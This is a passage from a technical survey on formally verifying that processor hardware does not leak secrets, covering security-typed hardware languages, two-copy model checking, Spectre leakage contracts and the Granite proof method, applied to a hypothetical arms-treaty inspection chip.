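The rules also reject some safe designs. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a trusted timer that limits how long untrusted code can use a processor. The natural design has each untrusted state subtract 1 from the timer. The compiler rejects this because untrusted states are changing a trusted register, even though they all change it identically and so reveal nothing. Caisson solves this with nested states. The designer moves the subtraction into a trusted parent state, which runs every cycle before the untrusted state inside it, and the compiler accepts the result.

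Li and colleagues used Caisson to build a processor that has a four-stage pipeline and a cache and alternates between trusted and untrusted programs. It took 724 lines of code, compared with 709 for the ordinary Verilog version. Its logic was 1.35 times as large as the unprotected processor's, compared with 3.34 times for a version with gate-level tracking at run time. The Caisson processor's extra area comes mainly from duplicated registers. Labels in Caisson are fixed when the chip is designed, so a register that serves both kinds of program needs a trusted copy and an untrusted copy.

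*Sapper* (Li, Kashyap and colleagues, 2014) removes this duplication by letting labels change while the chip runs. The compiler works out where a forbidden flow could happen and inserts circuitry there to check the labels. If a check fails, the chip skips the operation or performs a safe substitute that the designer chose. Software can relabel a word of memory from secret to public, but the hardware sets the word to zero as it does so. Sapper cannot declassify the data itself, so the treaty chip could not deliver its answer without an addition to the language.

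The Sapper team tested the language on a larger processor with a floating-point unit, written in about 5,400 lines. Sapper increased the logic by 4%, while Caisson doubled it and live gate-level tracking multiplied it by 7.6. Labels for the memory took another 3%. But a security mistake in Sapper becomes a malfunction, and the team spent about five times as long debugging the processor as writing it. If a check fails in a treaty chip during an inspection, the host's secret stays safe, but the inspector may get a wrong answer or none.

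SecVerilog allows labels to depend on run-time values but checks information flows at design time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on a MIPS processor with two added instructions for setting timing labels (*A hardware design language for timing-sensitive information flow security*, 2015). The security features had little effect on the processor's size, speed or power consumption.

A project poster, *Language Hardware Co Design for Practical and Verifiable Information Flow Control*, shows why shared hardware needs such labels. A cache has a public half and a secret half, and both use the same wires. No fixed label works for these wires, because public wires could not carry secrets and data on secret wires could not enter the public half. The designer instead gives them the label *Par(way)*, where *way* is the number of the half in use. The label is public when *way* is 0 and secret when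 it is 1. Code can then copy from the wires into the public half only in a branch where *way* is certain to be 0. The compiler checks conditions like this with Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true.

Labels that change can expose secrets. Suppose a shared register holds a secret while a mode bit is 1, and the register's label becomes public when the bit changes to 0. If the register keeps its contents, the secret becomes public without anyone having written a declassification. The survey by Hu and colleagues calls this implicit downgrading. A later version of SecVerilog deals with it by making the change from one clock cycle to the next explicit in the language, so that the compiler can compare old and new labels. *Secure Information Flow Verification with Mutable Dependent Types* (Ferraiuolo, Hua and colleagues, 2017) stresses that this version adds no hidden circuitry,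 because such circuitry can break a design's functions. For a treaty chip, that also means fewer circuits that appear in neither party's source code.

### HyperFlow

Most of these early processors kept programs at different security levels completely apart, but practical systems need some communication between them. *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow* (Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues, 2017) checked a design that allowed such communication but did not restrict how programs could lower labels. *HyperFlow* (Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) added those restrictions. Its designers rewrote Rocket, an open-source processor with a complete RISC-V instruction set, in a security-typed language called ChiselFlow.

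Every process, register and page of memory in HyperFlow has a label with a confidentiality part and an integrity part, each a short list of numbers. Data may flow from one label to another only if no confidentiality number goes down and no integrity number goes up. In the prototype, each part has two numbers from 0 to 3. On a treaty chip, the first could stand for the host and the second for the inspector. A host secret would have confidentiality (3, 0) and an inspector secret (0, 3), so neither could flow to the other party. Simple circuits can compare such labels anywhere in the processor.

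A process's label also limits what its timing may depend on. When the processor switches from secret work to public work, it finishes the instructions in progress, then clears the caches, branch predictors and stored address translations, so that the public program cannot detect traces of the secret one by timing its own instructions. One leak came from a two-entry buffer that holds writes until the cache is free, because writes left there by one program could delay the next. The designers now require all entries in the buffer to have the same label, and the processor empties it before a switch.

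Ferraiuolo and colleagues planned to update labels automatically, so that adding two registers would also combine their labels. They gave this up because a secret can affect whether and when a label changes. Programs must instead change labels with explicit instructions. An instruction that would break the rules does nothing, since even an error signal could carry information.

#### Lowering a label

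HyperFlow allows a program to declassify data only if parties with authority over the secret control the release. If *C* is the data's current confidentiality, *C'* the proposed one, *I* the data's integrity and *P* the integrity of the process, the rule for each number in the label is

*C* ≤ max(*C'*, min(*P*, *I*)).

A host secret can be lowered from 3 to 0 only if both the process and the data have host integrity 3. If the inspector alone chose the limit, the limit has host integrity 0, and so does the result of any comparison with it. The condition becomes 3 ≤ 0, which is false, so the processor does not release the answer. If both parties approved the limit and it has the integrity of both, the processor can release the answer. This rule prevents an inspector from finding the total by varying the limit.

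A matching rule for endorsement requires that the party that supplied the data be able to read it. This prevents someone from submitting information they cannot see and having the system treat it as trusted.

To test these rules, Ferraiuolo and colleagues wrote a small tax-preparation service. A customer sends private figures to a preparer, which computes the form using its own private data and sends it back. Neither trusts the other, and the processor stops the preparer from passing the customer's figures to anyone else. The arrangement resembles a treaty inspection, except that it relies on trusted software to assign the labels, so a host and an inspector would have to agree on that software.

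#### Cost

HyperFlow used 40,205 logic units on a programmable chip, about 17% more than the original processor's 34,508. It also used 50% more on-chip memory blocks, mostly to store labels. Both versions met a target of 25 megahertz, and the same floating-point circuit limited their speed.

Programs took 12.4% more clock cycles on average. Most of this came from the multiplier, which now always takes as long as its slowest case, so that its timing doesn't leak the numbers being multiplied. A multiplication benchmark took about 70% more cycles, while a sorting program took under 1% more. A chip that only adds and compares would avoid most of this slowdown. Each benchmark ran at a single security level, so the figures exclude the time spent clearing the caches and predictors at every switch between levels. Ferraiuolo and colleagues expect that time to be small because switches are tens of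 milliseconds apart.

#### What the theorem covers

Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved that hardware written in the core of ChiselFlow satisfies noninterference, including timing, provided it contains no downgrades. But HyperFlow's code downgrades 38 expressions. Most of these downgrades implement the new instructions for changing labels or calling code at another level, and a few are for convenience. One allows an unfinished cache operation to remain after a switch, which is harmless only if the software flushed the cache beforehand.

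The compiler checks that downgrades follow the declassification and endorsement rules, but Ferraiuolo and colleagues left it to future work to prove that these checks are sufficient. They also did not prove that programs running on HyperFlow keep their secrets. The prototype does not support input and output devices attached through memory addresses, which a treaty chip might need for its sensors.

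### SAFE

SAFE, a computer design from the same period, attaches a 59-bit tag to every word of data and lets software define what the tags mean. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2014) describes how the hardware uses these tags. Before executing an instruction, it looks up the tags involved in a small table of recently used rules. If a rule matches, it gives the tag for the result, which for an addition combines the tags of the two inputs. If no rule matches, a trusted program called the fault handler either adds a new rule or treats the instruction as a violation.

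The rule for storing data blocks any write to a public memory location if a secret influenced the program's path to that instruction. At run time, it stops the same kind of assignment that Caisson's compiler rejects in advance. The protection applies to any machine code, even if no special compiler has checked it.

Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues proved noninterference for a simplified SAFE in the Coq proof assistant (now called Rocq). They first proved it for an abstract machine with the information-flow rules built in, then proved that a more realistic machine, with a rule table and a fault handler written in machine instructions, behaves the same way. This gives a theorem about running programs, which HyperFlow lacks.

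But the theorem is about a model rather than a circuit, and the model has a stack in place of registers, one entry in its rule table and a handful of instructions. It leaves out downgrading and concurrency, and it halts at any violation. The theorem does not cover timing or what an observer learns from whether the machine halts. Ferraiuolo and colleagues note that designs which store recent rules and call software for the others can leak through timing, because a missing rule takes longer to process. A proof for the treaty chip would have to cover two of the things left out here, the deliberate release of the answer and the cycle in which it appears.

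### Choosing a typed language for a treaty chip

A security-typed compiler can check a whole processor in seconds, according to Ferraiuolo and colleagues. It also catches leaks without having to find the rare inputs that trigger them, because it rejects the line of code that copies the secret.

In exchange, engineers must write or rewrite the chip in an unfamiliar language. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) calls typed hardware languages inconvenient and error-prone, and says they easily produce false alarms. ChiselFlow reduces the work by inferring most labels, so designers only have to label each module's inputs and outputs. False alarms still affected HyperFlow, whose designers added redundant circuitry so the compiler could verify that slow floating-point operations could not leak information.

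The compiler also becomes part of the trusted computing base (TCB). ChiselFlow adds about 13,000 lines of code to an existing hardware language, mostly to check flows, and relies on the Z3 solver. An error in the checker could let a leak through, and an error in translation could turn safe source code into an unsafe circuit. The parties could guard against translation errors by running gate-level tracking on the finished netlist with tools that share no code with the compiler.

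Inspectors need to check labels and downgrades most closely. If an engineer marks a secret input as public, the compiler will accept a design that leaks it. HyperFlow's declassification rule restricts who can influence a release, but it still allows a sufficiently trusted process to release the entire total instead of the one-bit answer. An inspector would have a lot to check in a general-purpose processor with 38 downgrades. A chip that only counts and compares might need just one, on the line that releases *below*, and engineers from both sides could trace everything that feeds into it.

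## Checking a finished processor design with a model checker

A model checker works on ordinary RTL, so an inspector could run one on the host's finished design without rewriting the design in a security-typed language. The checker can also compare two runs of the chip directly, which avoids the false alarms of taint tracking.

### Two copies of one chip

The usual way to compare two runs is self-composition, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk proposed for programs in 2004. Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *SecIC3*, call it the most precise way to check information flow in hardware. For the treaty chip, an engineer would:

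1. put two identical copies of the chip's RTL side by side in one larger design;
2. connect both copies to the same public inputs, including the limit;
3. give each copy its own secret total, leaving both values open so that the tool has to consider every pair;
4. tell the tool to assume that both totals are on the same side of the limit, since the agreement lets the chip reveal which side;
5. add a wire that is 1 whenever a visible output differs between the copies, and ask the model checker whether that wire can ever be 1.

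The assumption about the limit specifies exactly what the chip may reveal, which taint labels cannot do. For example, if the limit is 800 billion, totals of 900,000,000,000 and 900,000,000,001 are both over it, but a chip with the hidden circuit that answers "below" whenever the total is odd would answer "not below" for the first and "below" for the second. The model checker would find such a pair, though the inspector still needs the separate proof of correctness.

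To prove that the wire stays at 0, the tool looks for an invariant, which is a statement that is true when the chip starts, remains true after any clock cycle, and implies that the outputs match. For the treaty chip, the invariant would include the fact that the bit counter has the same value in both copies. IC3, a widely used algorithm, takes states in which the outputs would differ, shows that the chip cannot reach them, and collects these facts until they form an invariant.

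### What each result means

A counterexample lists the inputs for every cycle and a pair of secrets for which the outputs differ. Anyone with the design can replay it in an ordinary simulator, so nobody has to trust the tool that found it. If the tool used a simplified model of part of the chip, the replay may show that the full design does not leak for those inputs and secrets.

A full proof covers every input and runs of any length, but it holds only under the assumptions the engineers gave the tool. If those assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them and every design passes, so an inspector has to read them as carefully as the property itself.

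A bounded proof covers only a certain number of cycles after the chip starts. After an hour on a floating-point multiplier, Tan and colleagues had covered 15 cycles, which would not rule out a Trojan that activates in the 16th. A timeout means the tool reached no result. A host could truthfully report "no leak found" after a full proof, a bounded proof or a timeout, so the inspector should ask which it was.

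### Spectre and leakage contracts

The two-copy check is enough for a chip that does one fixed job. General-purpose processors are harder to check because they run many programs and use speculative execution, which means that when they reach a branch, they predict which way the program will go and start executing the instructions there. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. In a Spectre attack, the attacker causes a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a secret and use it as the address of a second read. The processor cancels both reads, but the second has already changed the cache, and the attacker can detect the change by timing later reads.

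Fixing one such leak often leaves others nearby. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of L1TF, an attack that read data from the first-level cache. Intel responded by clearing that cache whenever the processor switched programs, but researchers then found they could extract data from several small buffers beside it.

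A leakage contract, the list of program events that may affect timing, divides the responsibility between software and hardware. If the programmer keeps secrets out of those events, the processor must keep them out of everything an attacker can observe. Two contracts are common:

- Under the constant-time contract, timing may depend on branch conditions, memory addresses and the inputs of instructions such as multiplication that can take a variable time. Cryptographers already write their code to keep secrets out of these.
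- Under the sandboxing contract, a program that never loads a secret into a register when it runs without speculation must not leak one when it runs with speculation.

To state the property, write *p* for the program and its public data, and *s1* and *s2* for two possible secrets. Let *C(p, s)* be the contract trace, the list of permitted events when a simple machine executes the program one instruction at a time. Let *O(p, s)* be what an attacker sees on the real chip. For Tan and colleagues, that is the sequence of addresses on the memory bus and the cycle in which each instruction commits, meaning that its result becomes permanent. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every *p*, *s1* and *s2*,

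if *C(p, s1) = C(p, s2)*, then *O(p, s1) = O(p, s2)* in every cycle.

This property has the same form as the treaty chip's, with the contract trace in place of the permitted answer *d(s)*. However, *d(s)* was a simple comparison, while *C(p, s)* is the history of a whole program running on another, simpler machine. Checking the property directly therefore requires two copies of the simpler machine, to find out whether the contract protects the program, and two copies of the real processor, to find out whether it leaks. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) call this a "4-copy property" in *Granite*.

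A processor can satisfy one contract and violate another. Tan and colleagues tested a small processor that withholds loaded data from later instructions until the load commits. They proved in 66 minutes that it satisfies the sandboxing contract, but the model checker found a leak under the constant-time contract in 0.4 seconds. The processor leaks because the constant-time contract allows secrets in registers, and this defence protects only data just loaded from memory.

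### From four machines to two

When Tan and colleagues checked four machines together, the model checker did not finish any proof within seven days, even for a simple processor that executes instructions in order. Their solution, Contract Shadow Logic, removes the two simple machines. A correct processor commits the same instructions with the same results as a simple machine, so the contract trace can come from the processor's own committed instructions. Engineers add "shadow" code to record these instructions and later remove it from the design. Adding it took 90 to 400 lines of Verilog and 3 to 10 hours of work per processor.

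However, two copies of a real processor can fall out of step. Suppose the copies first differ in cycle 50. When an instruction still in progress finishes, it may turn out that the program itself broke the contract, in which case the difference does not count as a leak. The shadow code therefore waits until both copies have finished the instructions that were in progress in cycle 50. If one copy commits an instruction before the other, the code pauses the first copy's clock until the other catches up.

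With this method, Tan and colleagues completed proofs for every secure version of a small out-of-order processor they had built. The slowest proof took 45 hours. The running time grew exponentially with the number of unfinished instructions the processor can track at once, which is only four in this design but over 100 in realistic ones.

Finding leaks was easier than proving their absence. On BOOM, an open-source processor that executes instructions out of order, the model checker found a leak after two hours. The program loads a secret from a misaligned address, then uses the secret as the address of another load. The misalignment causes an error and the processor cancels both instructions, but only after the secret has appeared on the memory bus. The researchers told the tool to ignore this kind of error, and after 8.7 hours it found a second leak, through illegal memory accesses. Under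 the constant-time contract, it also found one through wrong branch guesses. After they excluded these too, the tool ran for 24 hours without finding another leak or proving that there were none, so BOOM may have others.

### How the tools compare

Some tools check a simpler property, namely whether the time an operation takes depends on its data. *IODINE* (v. Gleissenthall, Kıcı and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool for finding and verifying the conditions under which a circuit runs in constant time. The later tool Xenon checks a module once and reuses the result wherever that module appears, which cut the check of an AES-256 encryption circuit from six hours to under three seconds.

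UPEC can handle much larger processors because it does not follow the chip from its starting state. Instead, experts write invariants by hand, and the tool checks that they still hold after one more clock cycle. Its proof for BOOM covers a defence that holds back every speculative load until the processor has resolved all earlier branches. This defence keeps the secret from spreading at all, so the invariant is fairly simple. Most other defences let secrets spread inside the processor and would need new invariants. Users must also name the source of speculation. They had named only branches, so UPEC missed the alignment leak.

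A variant called UPEC-DIT checks for instructions whose timing depends on their data. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) reports that some of the first proofs on BOOM took over 20 hours. The researchers then replaced complex parts with simpler models, which cut the two-copy design to about 47,000 bits of state, compared with more than 500,000 for a single full BOOM. They found data-dependent timing in branches, division and square roots.

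LeaVe searches for invariants automatically. It starts with a long list of candidates, such as "this register is equal in both copies", and deletes any that fail. On Tan and colleagues' small out-of-order processor, it deleted all of them and returned "unknown".

H-Houdini also learns invariants, for the safe instruction set property. This property holds if programs made only of certain instructions, such as addition, cannot reveal secret register contents through timing. According to the dissertation *Scalable Verification With Applications to Hardware Security*, a tool based on H-Houdini was the first to scale security verification to BOOM.

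| Tool | What it needs or assumes | Largest processor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon | conditions on the inputs, which it helps to find | ScarV, a RISC-V microcontroller | constant-time proof |
| UPEC | expert invariants and a named source of speculation | BOOM | partial proof for one defence; leaks from wrong branch guesses |
| LeaVe | a correct processor | Sodor, which runs instructions in order | proof; "unknown" after 2.1 hours on a small out-of-order design |
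| Contract Shadow Logic | a correct processor and added shadow code | BOOM for leaks, a small out-of-order design for proofs | several leaks; proofs in 10 minutes to 45 hours |
| H-Houdini | templates for invariants and expert annotations | BOOM in its largest version | safe instructions proved in 3.3 hours |

### The largest proof so far

The largest design with a model-checked proof of secure speculation is MegaBOOM, the biggest standard version of BOOM. Dong, Wang and colleagues present the proof in *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, which they completed after working out why earlier attempts stalled. They ran a model checker for an hour on a small BOOM and examined the facts it had collected. Over 70% of these facts concerned how the processor works, such as which entries of an internal table are in use, and most of those did not help prove security.

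They therefore replaced many modules with a much simpler model. For each pair of matching modules in the two copies, the model stores one bit, which records whether both have received identical inputs since the start. If they have, their outputs must be identical; otherwise, the outputs may be anything. This reduces the reorder buffer, a large table that keeps unfinished instructions in program order, to a single bit. The simplification cannot make the checker miss a leak, because two identical circuits with identical input histories always produce identical outputs.

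Sometimes this model is too crude. An adder's result depends on the numbers it adds, but when the result is ready should not. Engineers can add this timing rule to the model, and the tool then checks it separately on the real adder. Dong and colleagues simplified 42 modules to prove the safe instruction property, and only 10 of them needed such a check.

| Version of BOOM | Safe instruction property | Sandboxing contract, with added defence |
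|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 23 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Small | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Medium | 3.5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Large | 7 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Mega | 15 minutes | 2 hours 51 minutes |

Without the simplified modules, the model checker could not prove even the small version in 24 hours. The proof for MegaBOOM took 15 minutes on 11 processor cores, while H-Houdini had taken over 3 hours on 160.

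The sandboxing proof is for a modified BOOM. Dong and colleagues added a queue that withholds loaded data until the load commits. The queue's security does not depend on the processor committing instructions in order, because that order is hard to prove. The queue needs about as many gates as BOOM's register-renaming module. A faster defence, which withholds data only from instructions that could leak it, was much harder to verify. They verified it only on the tiny version, in 12.5 hours, and relied on several unproved assumptions. The proofs cover the processor core and allow for arbitrary data arriving from the unit that handles memory.

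A treaty chip that adds and compares would be far smaller than any of these. The limits matter more if the parties want a general-purpose processor that can run new software later.

### Faster model checkers in 2026

IC3 was not designed for two-copy problems. After showing that a state is impossible in the first copy, it must separately show that the same state is impossible in the second. To show that two 64-bit registers are always equal, it must rule out at least 128 cases, two for each bit. SecIC3 avoids the first problem by applying each fact about one copy to the other. It also adds a single bit that indicates whether the two registers differ, which often lets it rule out all 128 cases at once.

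Tan and colleagues tested SecIC3 on ten designs with a one-hour limit. It proved eight between 2 and 49 times faster than the best existing tool. It did not prove the other two, a floating-point divider and a floating-point multiplier.

While a divider is idle, its working registers may hold leftover secret data, so they can differ between the copies without causing a leak. They have to match only at certain stages of a calculation. In *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) let the tool test equalities that hold only in a given control state. This method proved the divider in 34 seconds, and it also proved another design on which the earlier methods had run out of time. On other designs, it was up to 10.8 times faster than SecIC3, but it was slower on some easy ones. The multiplier is still unproved.

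In *SLED-IFV* (2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to look for ways to simplify proofs. The model can suggest replacing a complicated circuit with a short summary of what the circuit guarantees, or it can list control signals that should stay equal in both copies. An ordinary solver must then prove that the real circuit fits the summary or that the signals stay equal, as well as the security property itself, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

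The model also writes tests of the set-up. In one, the solver must reject a deliberately false statement. In another, it must find a leak that the model has planted. These tests catch proofs that succeed only because the circuits are connected wrongly.

Dai and colleagues obtained proofs for all nine designs they tried. In the best case, solver time fell from 1,224 seconds to about 2, a 603-fold improvement. Two designs that the solver had failed to prove in 12 hours took less than a minute each. One was the small Ibex processor, although that proof covers only a fixed program. The model took about 25 seconds per attempt and usually needed one to four attempts. Without feedback from the solver, only six of the nine proofs succeeded.

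For a treaty, this would let the host use any AI system to find a proof without the inspector having to trust that system. Both parties would still need to trust the solver and the program that assembles the steps, because that program prevents the AI system from changing the property or adding an assumption.

### A component designed for proof

Another way to make verification easier is to keep secrets inside a very small part of the chip. Sequestered Encryption does this with a hardware enclave that runs no software, and secret data stays encrypted everywhere else. To add two secret numbers, the processor sends them to the enclave, which decrypts them, adds them, and encrypts the sum before returning it. Programs cannot branch on a secret or use one as a memory address. Instead, a special instruction chooses between two encrypted values without revealing which it chose.

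*Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* describes a 2023 proof that no program can extract secrets from this design, either directly or through timing. The researchers proved by hand that any sequence of the enclave's instructions is safe if the hardware meets certain conditions, then checked those conditions on the RTL with a commercial tool. They tested seven versions of the enclave, and the tool found the flaws in the four faulty ones. One of SecIC3's ten designs is a version of the enclave, and the time for its constant-time check fell from 92 seconds to 2.

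The proof assumes that the random number generator and the exchange of encryption keys work properly, and it does not cover power consumption or electromagnetic signals. In Sequestered Encryption, even the result of a comparison leaves the enclave encrypted. For a treaty chip, the parties would have to add an output that releases the agreed answer unencrypted and prove that no other data can leave through it.

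### Assuming that the processor computes correctly

Contract Shadow Logic gets its contract trace from the processor it is checking, so if the processor executes an instruction wrongly, the trace is wrong too. Suppose a Trojan makes a load from a public address return a secret, and the program then uses the loaded value as an address. The committed values differ between the two copies, just as they would if the program itself had loaded a secret. The sandboxing contract does not protect such runs, so the model checker discards this one and does not report the leak. A check with four machines would have reported it, because both simple machines would have loaded the public value.

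Tan and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by arguing that companies already put a great deal of work into verifying that their processors compute correctly. That defense is reasonable for accidental flaws, but an inspector also has to consider errors that the host planted. LeaVe makes the same assumption, and Dong and colleagues' sandboxing proof also relies on what the processor commits. Their safe instruction proof avoids the problem because its only condition is on which instructions enter the processor.

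The two-copy check of the treaty chip can avoid this problem too. The engineer has to tell the tool that both totals are on the same side of the limit. The engineer should calculate those totals from the incoming measurements with a separate adder, because if they are read from the chip's own register, a Trojan that corrupts the register could hide its leak in the same way.

A separate proof of correctness would close the gap in principle, but Lau and colleagues know of no work that combines the two kinds of proof into one theorem. They expect this to be difficult because the leading methods for proving correctness allow a loose match between the processor's state and the state the instruction set describes. Until someone combines them, an inspector who relies on these tools also has to audit the processor's RTL. Lau and colleagues' own method, Granite, instead proves correctness and confidentiality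 together in a proof assistant.

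## Proving a processor and its program together in a proof assistant

A proof assistant takes more human effort than a model checker because people write much of the proof. In return, engineers can extend a theorem about a processor to cover the program it runs.

### Refinement

A refinement proof shows that a simpler machine can do everything a more complicated one can. For a processor, the complicated machine is the circuit, which may have several instructions in progress at once, and the simpler machine is a specification that executes one instruction at a time. Once engineers have proved that the circuit refines the specification, a programmer or inspector can read the specification and ignore the circuit.

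To prove refinement, engineers define when a circuit state matches a specification state. They then show that whenever the circuit advances one clock cycle from a matching state, the specification can take zero or more steps to a state that matches the circuit's new one. By induction, the circuit and specification match in runs of any length.

The specification leaves some choices open so that it can cover many designs, which researchers call nondeterminism. It doesn't fix how many cycles an addition takes. It also lets the processor respond to an interrupt after any instruction. An interrupt is a signal from an outside device that makes the processor pause its program and run other code.

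Kami, a hardware language inside the Coq proof assistant (now Rocq), was the leading system for such proofs when it appeared in 2017. Andres Erbsen and colleagues at MIT later combined a Kami processor with proofs about software in a small device that switches a light bulb over a network. In 2024 they proved the correctness of the software for a garage-door opener that uses cryptography. These projects showed that proofs about different layers of a computer can be combined. However, Athalye (2024) points out in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, that they establish only correct function and do not rule out leaks. According to *heRVé*, a 2025 paper on a newer processor written in Rocq, Kami is no longer actively maintained. The newer processor can run a small operating system, but the proof that it executes RISC-V instructions correctly is still future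 work.

### Correctness proofs for processors in use

Engineers have also verified processors that were not designed for proof. Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, proved the correctness of a Microsoft extension of Ibex, the small open-source RISC-V core in OpenTitan. They used a commercial model checker instead of a proof assistant, but proved the same kind of theorem. They showed that, for runs of any length, the processor reads and writes memory in exactly the sequence the official instruction-set specification requires. They also proved that the processor never gets stuck, provided memory always responds within a set number of cycles.

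CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary memory addresses with "capabilities", which are addresses that carry limits on what a program may do with them. A program can narrow a capability's limits but never widen them, and the processor's memory protection depends on this rule. The proof effort exposed about 30 bugs, four of which broke the rule. Ploix and colleagues also verified the ordinary Ibex and found one bug, in the check on which memory the processor may fetch instructions from. lowRISC, the organisation that maintains Ibex, is using CHERIoT-Ibex on a development board called Sonata. *COSMIC Formal Verification* (Ploix, 2026) describes applying the same method to another capability processor.

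An inspector could repeat the Ibex proof without buying any software. According to lowRISC's *open source correctness proof for ibex*, free tools can now check all of the proof's roughly 900 properties in under 45 minutes, and the model checker can produce certificates that other programs can verify. The proof has caveats about how the processor fetches instructions, behaviour that the RISC-V standard leaves open, and the exact configuration of Ibex.

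lowRISC concludes that any security property of RISC-V itself therefore holds for Ibex. However, the RISC-V specification has no clock cycles, so the proof cannot rule out timing leaks of the kind that µCFI looks for.

This gap already existed in the 1980s, when the United States government's criteria for trusted computers required formal analysis of some hidden channels but accepted informal analysis for timing. According to Lau, the criteria described formal analysis of timing channels as "beyond current technology".

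### How refinement can hide a leak

Even if the specification includes clock cycles, a chip can still leak secrets through the choices that the specification leaves open. Suppose an interrupt arrives while the treaty chip is running its program, and the chip responds after instruction 100 if a secret bit is 1 but after instruction 101 if it is 0. The specification allows both responses, so the refinement proof succeeds, but anyone who can see when the response begins learns the bit.

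To see what went wrong, write *I(s)* for what the chip does when the secret is *s*. Write *S(c, s)* for what the specification does with the same secret when *c* settles the open choices. Ordinary refinement requires that

for every *s*, there is a *c* such that *I(s) = S(c, s)*.

The leaking chip passes, because *c* can be "after instruction 100" for one secret and "after instruction 101" for the other. Lau's solution is to reverse the order:

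there is a *c* such that, for every *s*, *I(s) = S(c, s)*.

The same *c* must now work for both values of the bit. "After instruction 100" fails when the bit is 0, and "after instruction 101" fails when it is 1, so the chip has no proof.

In a real processor, *c* has to be a rule instead of a fixed number, because the right moment depends on external input. The rule may use only public data, since a rule that depended on the secret bit could reproduce the leak. Lau calls this version "leakage-aware refinement".

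### Granite: timing as a function of public data

Granite, the method that Lau and colleagues published in July 2026, applies this idea to whole processors. As in the model-checking work, *C(p, s)* is the contract trace for public data *p* and secret *s*, and *O(p, s)* is what an observer sees. The proof must supply a function *T* such that, for every *p* and *s*,

*O(p, s) = T(p, C(p, s))* in every cycle.

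*T* never receives the secret, so its output depends only on public data and the permitted events. If two secrets give the same contract trace, *T* has the same inputs for both, and the observer sees the same thing. This implies the property that a model checker could check directly only by using four machines side by side.

The proof has to show that some *T* exists, but nobody has to trust or even read *T*. The same is true of the rule that decides when to take interrupts. The theorem also states that the processor's results agree with the instruction set, so it covers both correctness and confidentiality.

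#### The multiplier

Lau's multiplier provides a simple example of how to construct *T*. It takes one cycle if either number is 0 and, say, five cycles otherwise. Its contract reveals one bit about each multiplication, indicating whether either number was 0. *T* must compute from these bits when each result will appear.

Lau and colleagues construct *T* from a second copy of the multiplier. They give the copy two zeros if the bit shows that a number was 0, and two fixed nonzero numbers otherwise. When the real multiplier computes 6 × 7, the copy gets a different product but finishes in the same cycle. If an engineer later added a shortcut for multiplying by 1, the real multiplier would finish 6 × 1 early while the copy still took five cycles, and the proof would fail.

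The number five does not appear in the contract, so engineers can replace the multiplier with a faster one, or one with a different internal design, without redoing the proof of the processor around it. They only have to prove that the new multiplier meets the same contract.

#### The shadow core

Lau and colleagues used the same technique on a four-stage processor with branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts and connections to outside devices. In the proof, a "shadow core" runs alongside the real one. It has the same control logic and runs the same public program, but its data memory initially holds only dummy values, such as zeros.

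Left alone, the shadow core would soon go wrong, because it would make decisions based on the dummy values. When an instruction reaches the execution stage, the proof therefore corrects the shadow core using the contract trace. It supplies:

- whether a branch is taken;
- the address of a read from or write to memory;
- for a multiplication, two zeros or two nonzero numbers, depending on the permitted bit;
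- any value written to certain registers that control interrupts.

The shadow core gets no other information about the secret data. Lau and colleagues proved that its visible timing still matches the real processor's in every cycle. The shadow core exists only in the proof. A badly designed one would make the proof fail rather than make a leaking processor look safe.

The method rules out Spectre without a rule specific to it. The cancelled instructions in a Spectre attack do not appear in the contract trace, so the shadow core would use a dummy address where the real core used the secret one. If the address affected visible timing, the two cores would have different timing.

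For the same reason, the proof may use an entry in the contract trace only once the instruction is certain to complete. When the researchers added interrupts, they had to move this point later, because an interrupt can cancel an instruction that would otherwise have completed.

Adding branch predictors to the processor took less than a day and did not change the contract. Lau and colleagues verified a second, three-stage processor against essentially the same contract, but it needed a very different proof.

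#### The missing clause

The shadow core also explains the error that Lau found in the contract, which at first treated values written to two registers that configure interrupts as secret. One of these registers, *mtvec*, contains the address the processor jumps to when it takes an interrupt.

Suppose a program writes a secret value to *mtvec*. When an interrupt arrives, the real core jumps to that address, but the shadow core jumps to a dummy one. The two cores then execute different instructions, so their timing can differ. The proof therefore failed until Lau and colleagues made these writes public.

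Earlier researchers had verified constant-time software down to RISC-V instructions without noticing this problem. Proofs at that level don't require anyone to consider how the hardware uses the register. Two treaty parties who negotiated a contract by reading it line by line could easily make the same omission.

#### Adding a program

The processor theorem protects only programs that keep secrets out of the contract trace. Lau and colleagues therefore wrote an analysis tool that rejects a compiled program if a secret could affect a branch, a memory address or the timing of an instruction. They used Rocq to prove the tool sound. Writing the tool and its proof took about two days.

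They tested it on Salsa20, a standard encryption algorithm. They compiled an existing C version with ordinary tools and marked the key, the message and everything else in data memory as secret. The analysis accepted the program in under a second. Combining this result with the processor proof gives a single theorem that when this program runs on this processor, the visible timing is the same for any two sets of secrets.

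The instruction-set contract links the two proofs but does not appear in the combined theorem, so a mistake in it could make one of the proofs fail but could not make the theorem false. The compiler does not have to be trusted either, because the analysis examines the compiled program. The theorem covers only confidentiality, so it does not show that the program encrypts messages correctly.

#### What Granite leaves to trust

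Adding the Salsa20 proof removes the 700-line specification from the processor's trusted computing base (TCB), but the other items remain. One of them is the 200-line program that prints the proved design as SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog. Lau and colleagues wanted to prove this program correct, but they knew of no formal definition of SystemVerilog complete enough for the proof.

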